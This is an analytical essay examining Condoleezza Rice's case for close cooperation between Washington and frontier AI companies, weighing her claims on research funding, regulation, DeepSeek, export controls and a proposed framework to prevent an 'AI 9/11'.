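# Condoleezza Rice on cooperation between the US government and Silicon Valley on AI

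## Why Rice says government must work with the companies that build AI

Condoleezza Rice is an American political scientist and former diplomat who directs the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. She trained as a specialist on the Soviet Union, joined the Stanford faculty in 1981 and later became the university's provost. Under President George W. Bush she was national security adviser from 2001 to 2005 and secretary of state from 2005 to 2009. She now co-chairs the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR), an annual report that explains ten technologies to policymakers, and is a founding partner of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, an international consulting firm. Her background is in national security, and she works near Silicon Valley's technology executives.

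Since at least 2024, Rice has argued that Washington has to work closely with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. She often calls these companies "hyperscalers", though the word strictly means firms that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

### The argument

Rice makes her case in pieces, on different stages and to different audiences. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

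1. Private companies lead in frontier AI.
2. Government cannot match these companies, and would do badly at directing them.
3. A democracy, in practice the United States, must lead the technology.
4. So officials and companies must be in constant conversation.

Rice made the case for working with AI companies on a Stanford Engineering podcast, *The future of emerging technologies*, on 7 November 2025. Her Stanford colleague Russ Altman had said that four or five companies hold most of the power in AI, and that government and universities control them only "a little bit". Rice agreed that the private sector was in the lead. She said policymakers should first "make sure that we're in constant conversation about what's going on", and then work out how to enable the companies and turn their work to wider social purposes. If the hyperscalers want to lead, she said, "I'm okay with that." She did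 not want Washington to ask them to be "arms of the US government", because "that won't work".

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that government is trying to catch up. The Atlantic Council (2026) described Anthropic's Mythos as one of several recent models that were changing global security. A private firm's product release can now affect security in ways that people used to associate with weapons programmes.

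The second premise combines a claim about capacity with a claim about judgement. Rice illustrated the claim about judgement with a story at the Aspen Security Forum's panel *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* on 19 July 2024. William Perry, who ran research at the Pentagon under President Carter and later became secretary of defence, testified in 1978 that he could not see why anybody would want a personal computer. Rice counts Perry among the smartest people she knows, and if he could not foresee the market, a committee will not. "Government isn't very good at picking winners and losers," she concluded. That seems right, but a government can require a company to test a dangerous product without guessing which product will sell, so the story counts against industrial planning much more than against safety rules.

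The claim that government "cannot match" the companies' capacity is true of training frontier models but not of many other capabilities. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things that the federal government has and no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This qualification probably helps Rice's case, because a government with nothing to offer could only learn from the companies. If the companies have the models and the government has the intelligence about who wants to steal or misuse them, each has a reason to talk to the other. Rice came close to this point on 17 March 2026, when she chaired a panel at the Hoover Institution's *Productivity Gains And Labor Pains*. "Governments can't do it alone," she said, describing the private sector as a major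 player in what people tend to think of as governance.

The conversation must be constant because AI changes so quickly that an official who is briefed once a year will be out of date for most of it. Rice often says that when she asks the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li what is on the frontier, Li asks whether she means the six-week frontier. Officials of the other party have made the same observation. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024), then President Biden's national security adviser, warned that a given AI application could look fundamentally different six weeks later.

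### How this departs from Vannevar Bush's model

Rice compares the present with an arrangement she credits to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research in the Second World War. In *Care and Feeding Transformative Tech*, a Stanford Emerging Technology Review conversation with Senator John Hickenlooper, she called it "an absolutely brilliant idea". The federal government would pay for the best proposals in basic research, which aims to understand something and has no foreseeable commercial use. Universities would do the work with their own faculty and students. Many projects would fail, but companies would commercialise the successful ones, and the whole economy would benefit.

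Google is the standard example of a company that grew out of federally funded research. In the foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), Rice and her co-chairs trace Google to a National Science Foundation grant to Stanford professors who were studying digital libraries in 1993, when the world had about a hundred websites. For a while, AI developed the same way. University researchers worked on neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s with no prospect of a return, which came only once there was enough compute, the processing power that trains and runs models.

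Under that model the government chose what to fund, and because universities publish, its officials could read the results as soon as anybody else. Frontier AI reverses much of this, because companies fund the research, run it and own the results. Mark Horowitz, who chairs Stanford's electrical engineering department, gave part of the reason at the SETR launch on 28 January 2026 (Hoover Institution, 2026). Computing got steadily cheaper for decades, but that improvement has levelled out over the last ten years, so more computing now costs more money, and AI infrastructure needs private capital on a huge scale. This money has also attracted researchers, and in 2022 more than 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from American universities took jobs in industry.

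Rice wants to keep Bush's model and still asks Washington to fund university research. She calls herself a capitalist but says that the profit motive should not drive everything. She suggested to Altman that the flow "may work in reverse a little bit now", with companies investing in university laboratories and lending them staff.

Under Bush's arrangement, the government funded the research, so it could see the work and had some say over it. Rice offers "constant conversation" in place of the grant. This is a weaker instrument because the government can't attach conditions as it could with a grant, and the company decides how much to tell it.

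### 300 chips and 350,000

The SETR foreword illustrates the change in scale by comparing two planned purchases of advanced Nvidia chips. In 2024 Princeton University announced that it would draw on its endowment to buy 300 chips for research, at a cost of about $9 million. Meta announced plans to buy 350,000 of the same chips by the end of that year, roughly 1,170 times as many, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. The price per chip was similar, some $30,000 for Princeton and a little under $29,000 for Meta, so the difference in quantity came almost entirely from Meta's plan to spend more than a thousand times as much.

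These announcements date from 2024, and larger spending plans soon followed. In January 2025 President Trump unveiled Stargate, a data-centre venture of SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. Fox News reported an initial investment of $100 billion, due to grow to $500 billion over Trump's term. The larger sum is fifty times Meta's chip order, although it pays for whole data centres, not just chips. The number of frontier labs has stayed small. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put it at roughly five.

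The comparison supports Rice's claim at Aspen that no university "nor combination of universities" can do what Microsoft does. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) similarly describes contracts for large-scale compute as far beyond the budgets of most academics. But ten billion dollars is a large sum for a university like Princeton and an ordinary one for Congress, and Rice herself pointed out to Altman that Washington had recently taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. At Aspen she also named the national laboratories, which the government owns, as one possible home for computing power outside commerce. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the second premise, that the government has not matched the companies and lacks the people to do so quickly. This is a good reason to talk to the companies now, but a poor reason to think that the state could never build such systems.

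### Mistakes in the open

Rice bases her case for the third premise on a thought experiment. She asked the Aspen audience to imagine that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union had won the race for nuclear weapons, and then to consider AI, whose dangers nobody can list in advance. If something goes wrong in the United States, she argued, there will be investigative reporters, congressional hearings and whistleblowers, but "I can guarantee you that won't happen in Beijing." This is the reasoning behind her slogan, "run fast, run hard".

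She has hardly changed the argument since. In February 2025 she told Fox News that China would treat AI as it had treated COVID, by hiding problems and lying about them. That November she conceded to Altman that there would be mistakes and said "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy". She gave this as one reason for preferring light-touch regulation. She repeated the point about the press and elected representatives at the SETR launch. Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice warns that the AI race* (2026) reports that she made it again that year to financial executives.

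This is persuasive as a comparison of two political systems, and the American press keeps providing examples. In November 2026 unnamed sources told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI safety centre were informally reporting to a White House office. Rice expects a democracy to bring out stories like this one, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and it is hard to picture a Chinese equivalent. But the arrangement it describes may have damaged a body whose job is to find problems early.

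The inference starts to weaken here because exposure comes after the harm. Exposure is enough when the harm is small enough to survive and visible enough to notice, and when somebody then acts on what was revealed. Rice knows these limits better than most. She was national security adviser on 11 September 2001, and in 2004 she testified in public before the commission that investigated the attacks. The commission did what democratic inquiries are supposed to do, but it could only do so after the attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people.

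Some of the people building AI doubt that there will be many chances to learn such lessons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that humanity has "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). The columnist Thomas Friedman raised this problem with Rice on 19 October 2026, saying that everyone was waiting for a "Goldilocks moment", an AI event big enough to make America and China agree on guardrails but small enough not to end the world. Rice replied that "something's going to happen that nobody foresaw", and that the government should prepare with early warning systems, intelligence on adversaries and a plan for managing the consequences, according to *Condoleezza Rice and journalist Thomas Friedman debate American militaristic foreign policy*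 (Fallon, 2026). She had already told the financial executives that she wanted companies and government to work within a common framework to prevent "an AI 9/11". But early warning requires someone outside the company to see trouble before the public does, and a free press alone does not provide that.

The SETR foreword, which carries Rice's name as co-chair, says that independent analysis of AI's weaknesses will become more important and more difficult as talent and compute gather in a few firms. If so, the outside scrutiny that Rice relies on is weakening in the industry where she needs it. A reporter can find a whistleblower, but finding a flaw in a model is much harder when only its maker has the computers to study it.

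Rice also talks as if only the winner of the race will have surprises, so that an American lead would bring them into the open. But China will keep building AI from second place, and its concealed accidents could still do harm abroad. At Aspen in 2024 she said that China could not do generative AI because it had been denied the chips, though it would catch up eventually. Within a year, the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the industry. In 2026 she told audiences that China's cheap models were spreading faster than American ones. Rice handles the issue better in the foreword than in her speeches. There, she and her co-chairs call scientific cooperation with China essential for reducing shared risks, such as an accident involving AI in nuclear command, and they cite the safety work that American and Soviet scientists did together in the Cold War.

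Even if the third premise is right and the United States must win, that does not settle how Washington should deal with the companies. Rice's own analogy supports a government-run project, which she does not want, since the United States won the nuclear race with the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran and Vannevar Bush helped to launch. The race can also be a reason for the government to step in where companies would hold back. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster building of AI infrastructure, argues that American developers are racing one another as well as China, and that any firm that spends enough on security to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its rivals. Even if each firm is run by the "good citizens" Rice says she knows, the models could still be stolen. Talking to the firms one at a time would not change that incentive, but a subsidy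 or a rule that covered all of them might.

Rice's best reply is that governments regulate badly when they do not understand what they are regulating, and proposed rules give her some support. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require government evaluators to assess each frontier model before release. It noted that the evaluators could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. A shortage of either would also hamper the cooperation Rice favors, because officials who cannot test a model have no good way to tell whether the company is describing it accurately.

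## The gap between Washington and Silicon Valley, and Hoover's efforts to close it

Officials and companies can only be in constant conversation if they understand each other, and Rice thinks they often don't. On 16 June 2025, at the launch of the Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA), the Hoover programme that now houses SETR, she recalled the "track two" meetings she had known as a Soviet specialist. In these meetings, Americans and Soviets who had left government discussed things that serving officials could not easily raise, but mostly, she said, "they didn't speak the same language". She sees the same problem between Washington and Silicon Valley, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript.

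Washington's main problem is speed. In the foreword to Stanford University's 2026 review, Rice and her co-chairs describe federal and state officials as struggling to keep up with new technology and its implications. On the industry side, Rice and Amy Zegart, the political scientist who directs the TPA, wrote in an early 2025 article for Fox News that engineers, investors and executives are policymakers too, "even if they may not realize it". Their example was an early version of Google's Gemini model, which produced images of female popes and Black Nazis. By their account, Google's engineers had put countering bias ahead of historical accuracy, a choice about public life made outside government.

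Others described this gap long before the current models existed. Defense One (2018) contrasted Washington's leaders, mostly lawyers, with Silicon Valley's, mostly engineers, and reported that many people in technology companies had deep ethical concerns about helping soldiers kill people. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found their reluctance inexplicable: "Hey, we're the good guys." But an engineer who won't work on weapons may understand the Pentagon and still disagree with it. In Lawfare's *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, Zegart attributed part of the trouble to conflicting interests and real differences over policy, and a large part to culture. Hoover's programmes are mostly designed for the cultural part. Helping the two sides understand each other won't do much to resolve a conflict of interest, and might even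 sharpen it.

### DeepSeek

Rice's favourite example of the gap is DeepSeek, whose R1 model rattled American markets in January 2025. Six months earlier, she had told the Aspen Security Forum that China lacked the chips for generative AI. She had also expected the Communist Party to hold Chinese models back by insisting that they follow Xi Jinping Thought. She thought China would catch up eventually, but evidently not so soon.

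Rice's explanation of the surprise has changed. Soon after the release, she and Zegart wrote that "few would have predicted" it and called it a "near-miss". They pointed to a weakness in American intelligence, which they said looks abroad and has never been good at comparing American technology with everybody else's. In 2026, according to Funds Society, Rice told financial executives that the release had stunned all the national security experts but no AI scientists, because the scientists "were reading the academic papers".

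Some evidence supports this. DeepSeek published the first of its main papers in January 2024, a year before the shock. Anshumali Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, called DeepSeek's arrival "entirely expected" in the university's *Rise of DeepSeek*. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*.

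But the two groups differed less than she suggests. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said DeepSeek had stunned industry as well as government. The Cipher Brief noted that some Pentagon employees had reportedly opened the chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

Rice's own experience fits awkwardly with her account. When she spoke at Aspen, SETR had been out for eight months, and she likes to point out that she can walk to the best computer scientists in the world in fifteen minutes. If those scientists all knew from the papers what China could do, she had not learned it, even though she co-chaired a project meant to pass such knowledge on. Perhaps they were less sure at the time than she now remembers; if not, having them nearby was not enough to keep her informed.

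Funds Society also reported her as saying that none of DeepSeek's scientists had studied outside China. This comes from a summary of her talk, so she may have put it more carefully, but as it stands the claim is wrong. The SETR foreword, which she signed, says that more than half of DeepSeek's leading researchers trained entirely in China, and it cites a Hoover study. In that study, Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. A Hoover Institution (2026) update added two more papers:

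| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors listed | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Affiliated with a US institution at some point | 49 | 80 |

Zegart and Johnston name three authors who studied abroad, one at Purdue University in Indiana, one in Germany and one in Singapore. The core team doesn't fit Rice's claim either. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, the update found only ten whose whole recorded careers were at Chinese institutions.

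The numbers may somewhat overstate the researchers' foreign experience. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that may be confusing people who share a name. For example, it lists Boston Children's Hospital, an unlikely employer, among the current American employers of DeepSeek's researchers. Even so, the difference between "more than half" and "all" matters for policy, because American universities had a chance to keep some of these researchers. About a quarter of those in the first study had spent time at American institutions, and most of them went back to China.

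### A senator's question

Rice traces Hoover's response to a visit by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, in about 2022. Warner knew the technology industry, having co-founded a company that became the mobile phone operator Nextel. Hoover had Stanford scientists come to him to explain their fields. Rice says he asked at the end how he could keep up when everything was changing so fast. Zegart instead remembers him asking how Stanford was thinking about emerging technology, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript of a January 2024 event. Rice's version better explains why a day of briefings led to a permanent programme.

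Hoover was also running its own track two meetings between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Rice announced SETR at a reception for one of them on 30 November 2022, saying that there needed to be "some translation" between the two places, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022). The guests included General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then chief of staff of the Air Force, who summarized the problem as "We don't know what we don't know." His presence makes "track two" a slightly loose name, since the term usually refers to unofficial talks.

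Next, Hoover needed scientists. Rice told Russ Altman on the Stanford Engineering podcast that she and Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, had held a series of open lunches for anyone who wanted policymakers to understand their work. She was surprised at how many came. She thought the attendees were good citizens who also wanted to head off regulation that would get in their way. But in the Hoover Institution's *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review* (2023), Widom recalled only two lunches of about a dozen people each, for which she had picked faculty members she already knew were interested in policy. So the turnout was good news for the project, but it is weak evidence about engineers in general and no evidence about engineers at AI companies.

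Rice also hosted professors for dinner at her house, according to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*. She told reporters in December 2023 that she was thinking of the nuclear era, when policy experts and scientists worked together on a danger that neither group could handle alone.

About 75 faculty members took part in SETR before it published its first report in November 2023. In the 2026 edition, a senior Stanford professor leads the work on each technology and gives a seminar to the other contributors, while postdoctoral researchers and students interview faculty and draft background material. Every chapter covers the basics of a field, recent advances, what may come next, and the issues policymakers will face.

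Former officials on the advisory board warned that a report would not be enough. This surprised Widom, who said she had imagined handing a congressman an excellent paper that he would "sit down at night and read". Her surprise suggests that the gap runs in both directions. SETR therefore added briefings in Washington, roundtables for chief executives and journalists, and boot camps lasting several days for congressional staff. The TPA combined this work with projects on space, biotechnology, defence and how to avoid being surprised by China. At its launch Zegart said, only half joking, that its theory of change was to feed people well and bring them together.

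### Educating before regulating

SETR's reports make no specific policy recommendations. Rice and her co-chairs explain in the foreword that Washington is "littered with" reports whose advice was soon forgotten or out of date, and that the project's job is "informing, not advocating". Members of both parties can therefore attend its launches without endorsing anything. Warner appeared at the first Washington launch with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Two more senators, one from each party, came to the launch in January 2026.

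The project is not entirely neutral. The foreword argues that the United States should lead in technology and that Washington should pay for more university research, some of which Stanford would do. At a Senate launch in February 2025, Zegart said that SETR's only "ask" was how it could help. Minutes earlier, Rice had urged the audience to remember universities' contributions when considering federal funding, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). Rice makes a good case for basic research, but she is advocating as an interested party.

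The format follows a rule Rice gave at Aspen: "let's try to educate before we start regulating". Badly informed regulation can do harm by banning something harmless or missing the real danger. But Rice also said at Aspen that nobody could tell Congress what the future would look like, and she often repeats Fei-Fei Li's remark about the six-week frontier. If both are true, officials will never finish learning. Without some standard for how much understanding is enough, her rule could justify putting off regulation forever.

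Politics may be a bigger obstacle than ignorance, and a boot camp won't fix it. At the January 2024 launch, Warner listed social media measures that he had thought were "total no brainers" and that Congress had still not passed. One would have applied television's disclosure rules to political advertisements on Facebook. Members of Congress know what a political advertisement is, so presumably politics stopped them from passing it.

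### Evidence that it works

By Hoover's count, more than a hundred scholars from forty departments and institutes now take part. In the year before the 2026 edition, they briefed senior people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. Young said in 2025 that he had read the review consistently since it began. These are signs of effort and demand, but they don't show whether anyone made a better decision. Zegart has joked that her secret metric is the mix of people on her corridor, "Nerd Alley", which had reached equal numbers of physicists and political scientists.

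At the January 2026 launch, Widom said that when she began discussing the project with officials two years earlier, about a third of their questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, according to the Hoover Institution. It is hard to credit SETR with this change, since AI was in the news every day. The change may even be a bad sign for a review of ten technologies. Widom then encouraged her audience to read about biotechnology, and Rice had already remarked to Altman that everyone in Washington had "learned to spell AI now", when much of what mattered was AI combined with something else.

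Basic research is a harder test of SETR's influence. The project's leaders most want Washington to understand the value of such research, but Washington's record of supporting it is poor. The foreword itself reports that the government scrapped the big funding increases promised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and that new budget proposals would cut the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The cuts might have been worse without SETR. But Young helped write the 2022 act before the first review came out, so the project may be reaching people who already agree with it.

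Hoover could use the boot camps to gather better evidence. If more staff apply than it has room for, it could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could test whether those who got in were better than those who didn't at spotting a false technical claim in a company's testimony.

### Who is in the room

The guests at the TPA's launch included venture capitalists, private equity investors and technology executives. Rice said that Hoover chose the word "accelerator" partly for its associations in venture capital. Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, was the guest at SETR's first launch. SETR's advisory board has included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Gates, the former defence secretary and a partner in Rice's consulting firm. A programme about Silicon Valley almost has to include such people, and they know a great deal. But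 they also tend to gain when the government buys technology and to lose when it regulates, which is a reason to have university scientists do the teaching, as SETR does.

Rice has had business interests in technology for years. The file-storage company Dropbox listed her in its 2018 prospectus as a director since April 2014. Her consulting firm had advised Dropbox on management in the year before she joined, according to *One of the Most Powerful Women in U.S. Government Joins Dropbox's Board* (Mikel, 2014), which cites Bloomberg Businessweek.

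Her closer tie to AI was with C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and government agencies. She sat on its board until her term ended at the annual meeting in October 2026. For the financial year to April 2026, C3 AI paid her no cash but granted her share options that it valued at $349,989, and at the end of that year she held options on 518,870 shares. The board classed her as an independent director, which under New York Stock Exchange rules means that she had no other material relationship with the company, but she could still have had a stake in how the government treats AI. C3 AI's *Board of Directors* describes Thomas Siebel, the company's founder and chief executive, as a director of the Hoover Institution.

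None of this shows that money shaped her views. C3 AI does not build frontier models, and her belief that democracies must lead in powerful technologies fits the rest of her career. Her financial interests matter more when she asks an audience to rely on her judgement, as when she vouches for technology executives as good citizens or advises against regulating too soon. Listeners deserved to know about both her consulting firm and C3 AI, but the biography that Hoover published with the TPA launch leaves out C3 AI, although she was on its board at the time.

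## What Rice wants government, companies and universities to do

Rice has made many policy recommendations in her own name, although SETR's reports make none. Between 2024 and 2026 she asked the federal government to fund research, adopt an immigration policy that brings in talent, help with energy, and avoid choosing which technologies should succeed. She wants companies to lead AI development and share some of their money and staff with universities. Universities would continue doing research that can't yet be sold, provided they can get enough compute.

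### Research money, energy and talent

Rice's most consistent request is for more government funding for basic research. In July 2024 she told the Aspen Security Forum that the government was "falling down" on basic research, and that the National Science Foundation's funding had dropped while funding for medical research had held up. In February 2025 she told Fox News that Washington should spend more on frontier technologies at universities such as Stanford and MIT.

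In the foreword to Stanford University's 2026 review, Rice and her co-chairs write that federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 per cent in 2016. China still spends less than the United States on basic research, but its spending is rising six times as fast and will overtake America's by the end of the decade if both trends continue.

The first pair of numbers supports her argument less than it seems to. The 2016 figure was about ten years old when the review came out. In 1964 the United States was near the peak of its spending on the Moon landings, so a good deal of that 1.86 per cent went on building rockets rather than on basic research. The economy also grew more than fourfold between the two dates, so the government spent more in real terms in 2016, even though the share had fallen by almost two-thirds. The comparison with China is closer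 to her point because it covers only basic research. It depends on the trends of 2012 to 2024 continuing, and it leaves out the cuts that the Trump administration proposed for 2026, which would lead China to overtake the United States sooner.

Rice calls energy and talent "enablers" of the race with China. On the Stanford Engineering podcast in November 2025, she said the United States was "not in a great position" on energy. She described an old, dispersed grid and hyperscalers looking for their own sources of power. She did not say whether Washington should build power lines, speed up permits or let the companies generate their own power.

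She also told Altman that the country had to keep training PhDs and bringing in the best students. Immigration had already come up that July in the Big Technology Podcast's *Condoleezza Rice* (2025). Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, had made the strongest case for it at Aspen. She said that China produces more AI researchers than any other country and that half of them work in the United States. Companies can offer such people high salaries but need the government to give them visas.

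Rice does not want officials to choose the technologies, and she cites William Perry's failure to see the point of a personal computer as a warning. But she applies this rule loosely. She described the federal government's investment in Intel to Altman as a new concept for the country and did not object to it, though buying part of one chipmaker looks very much like picking a winner. She also expected the government to start asking AI companies to "invest more in the American economy".

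### What universities need from companies

Altman asked Rice whether companies with customers all over the world would act in America's interest, and suggested that policy might have to be more aggressive there. Rice answered that Washington should not try to make them arms of the government. She would rather let them "do what the companies do", but she would like them to help universities too. She said universities are struggling to match companies on pay and compute, and that quantum research is probably further along in industry as well. She suggested that companies invest in university research and that the two sides lend each other people.

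In their foreword, Rice and her co-chairs cautioned against treating private investment as a substitute for federal funding, because investors expect a return and so prefer research that pays off sooner. Scientists at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, invented the transistor, but Rice told Altman that such laboratories became "cost centers" and that many of their best people escaped to universities. A company that pays for a university laboratory could also lose interest, or it could want a say in what the laboratory publishes. Such influence would matter most for research into the weaknesses of the company's own models. Rice did not tell Altman what terms universities should insist on.

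Staff exchanges seem more promising, since a visiting engineer brings knowledge of frontier systems that isn't in published papers. But they could also make AI researchers leave universities for industry faster, because a professor who spends a year on a company salary may not come back.

Rice suggested at Aspen that compute could be provided through either partnerships or the national laboratories. In its 2025 plan, the White House preferred to improve the financial market for compute, making it more like the spot and forward markets for other goods. It hoped this would spare academics and start-ups from signing long contracts with hyperscalers. Such a market would help a laboratory that has money and needs many chips for a month, but would do little for one without money. A national laboratory could instead allocate computing time on scientific merit, much as the National Science Foundation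 awards grants. Officials would then choose projects rather than companies, which fits Vannevar Bush's model and shouldn't trouble anyone who worries about the government picking winners.

Rice accepts that companies will lead, but she does not want profit alone to determine how AI develops, and she looks to universities for balance. Universities can do research that companies neglect, but they have little influence over what companies build and sell. For that, Rice relies largely on the character of the people in charge. She told Altman that she knows many of them and that they want to be "on the right side of history". The same month, The Brown Daily Herald (2025) reported her saying that if anyone builds a generally intelligent robot, she wants it to speak English, because "I trust us with that kind of technology", though in practice "us" would probably mean whichever company built it.

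Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argued that the labs' decisions must serve the public interest and that self-regulation is not enough to ensure this. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, so he has more faith in regulators than Rice does. The government can also take the milder approach of paying for what it wants. Rice hopes that AI will help teachers give schoolchildren individual instruction, and school districts could encourage companies to develop tools for this by buying them.

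### Light-touch regulation

At Aspen, Rice was warier of regulation than the two companies on stage with her. The moderator, Alex Ward of Politico, said that the Republican platform would let companies lead, and asked whether this appealed to the two companies. Teresa Hutson, a Microsoft vice president, replied that her company had "actually called for regulation". She did not want fifty states writing their own rules, and said that everyone could agree to regulate fake pornography of teenage girls, for example. Makanju wanted to balance innovation with the trust that people need before they will use AI. She thought the parties agreed more on AI than on perhaps any other subject.

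"I don't think you have to worry," Rice told them. "You will end up being regulated." She advised them to be careful what they asked for, because "regulators will regulate, even if they don't understand what they're regulating".

The companies had a financial interest in a single federal law, which is cheaper to follow than fifty state laws, and Hutson more or less said so. But Rice's objection does not apply to Hutson's example, since Congress can ban fake sexual images of real people without knowing what AI will be able to do in 2030. Rules about the capabilities of frontier models are harder to write. For these, Makanju praised the government's AI Safety Institute, which could bring some science to a conversation she called "vibes based". She said people did not even know what catastrophic risk meant or how to measure it. If regulators don't understand AI, the government can hire people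 who do, so Rice's argument is also a reason to fund the institute.

Rice told Fox News in February 2025 that "regulation will come" and asked only that it not stop "the innovative impulse". She found Europe's regulatory instincts troubling, but at Aspen she had also called for more dialogue with European democracies, so that Europe would not do the regulating while America did the innovating. She did not say on either occasion which specific rules she would accept, so "light touch" is a poor guide to how Congress should vote on a given bill.

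### Export controls and the spread of American models

Rice is much more comfortable with limits on what China can buy. She joked to Altman that national security people like her love export controls because controls are about all they can do. But she said that against China they are "only good for a little while". She wants Washington to "control what we can and what we must" and put its main effort into innovating faster. In June 2026 she still partly credited chip restrictions for America's lead, according to Funds Society.

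A month later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Rice's view that controls only buy time. Moonshot might have caught up sooner without the controls, so its progress doesn't show that they failed.

She worries more about who will supply AI to the rest of the world. She told Altman that the United States had kept Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, out of 5G networks in what she called "the American security core", meaning Europe, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Huawei won in most other places, and she expects its customers to stay with it for 6G. She does not want to repeat the mistake with AI. Chinese models are cheaper and use less energy, and she wants American models in use all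 over the world before Chinese ones become established. The White House plan similarly argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

Herbert Lin, who directs SETR, warns policymakers against "frontier bias", the tendency to overrate the most advanced technology and underrate less advanced alternatives, according to the Hoover Institution. In much of the world, a cheap Chinese model that is good enough could beat a better American one.

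The comparison with Huawei only partly works. A 5G network consists of masts and switches that an operator keeps for years, whereas a business can often change its AI model by rewriting some software. A country is more likely to find it hard to switch if it also builds its data centres around one side's chips. Huawei also competed on price, which points to a problem for Rice's plan. American companies acting commercially will look for customers who can pay, and they may neglect the poorer countries she has in mind. Washington could subsidize them to serve those countries, but then they would be working for the state rather than acting as ordinary businesses.

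Security concerns can also limit exports of American AI models, and officials may be most reluctant to spread the ones that would most impress foreign customers. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner noted alongside Zimmermann's article.

### A framework to prevent "an AI 9/11"

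According to Funds Society, Rice called for a framework that would align the interests of infrastructure providers, frontier developers and the federal government. It was meant to avoid "an AI 9/11" without slowing innovation. She made the proposal to financial advisers at INSITE, the bank BNY's annual conference in Colorado, and argued for minimal regulation in the same talk.

BNY (2026) announced Rice's session for a conference that ran from 1 to 4 June but did not say which day she would speak. On 2 June an executive order provided for developers to submit frontier models to the government voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* is dated the same day. If Rice spoke after the order, she may have been asking for more than it offered, but if she spoke on 1 June, the order roughly met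 part of her request a day later.

Funds Society reported the purpose of Rice's proposal and the three parties involved, but no duties, powers or penalties. Rice may have said more on stage. The reported proposal leaves open whether a developer would have to tell the government about a dangerous test result, whether anyone could delay a release, and what would happen to a company that refused to take part.

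Its most useful feature is that it separates infrastructure providers from developers, which Rice usually groups together as "hyperscalers". A company that rents out data centres can see which customers are using huge amounts of compute and cut them off. It could therefore restrain a reckless developer, though this works less well when the same company is both provider and developer, as Google is.

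In October 2026, Rice called for early warning and crisis planning, which roughly match situational awareness and incident response, two of the three capacities that CNAS wants the government to build. She has said less about the third, policy agility, which concerns how rules should change as AI does.

Rice's colleague Philip Zelikow, who ran the staff of the 9/11 Commission and then worked for her at the State Department, has since gone further. On 2 December 2026 the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust* described a plan he had written for a team there. He thinks there is no time to wait for a formal system of federal regulation. He wants companies to sponsor an independent non-profit institute that would pool good engineering practice and share standards as they develop, though companies would still choose whether to follow them. The government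 would make its review of models before release more transparent and set up a joint centre for warnings from all sources, foreign and domestic. Zelikow probably wants such a centre because the CIA and the FBI each held pieces of the 2001 plot and failed to put them together. The plan is his and not Rice's, but it gives her early warning system a definite form.

The history of 9/11 suggests a need for firmer rules than Rice has asked for. Before the attacks, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and they hired contractors whose screeners often earned close to the minimum wage. Two months after the attacks, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, and regulators later required stronger cockpit doors rather than letting airlines decide whether better security was in their interest.

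AI companies and the government share some interests, such as preventing the theft of models. They are more likely to clash when a company has finished a model that officials think is dangerous, because the company would bear the cost of delaying its release while everyone shared the benefit. A voluntary framework is weakest in this case, and a single developer that stayed out could be enough to cause a disaster.

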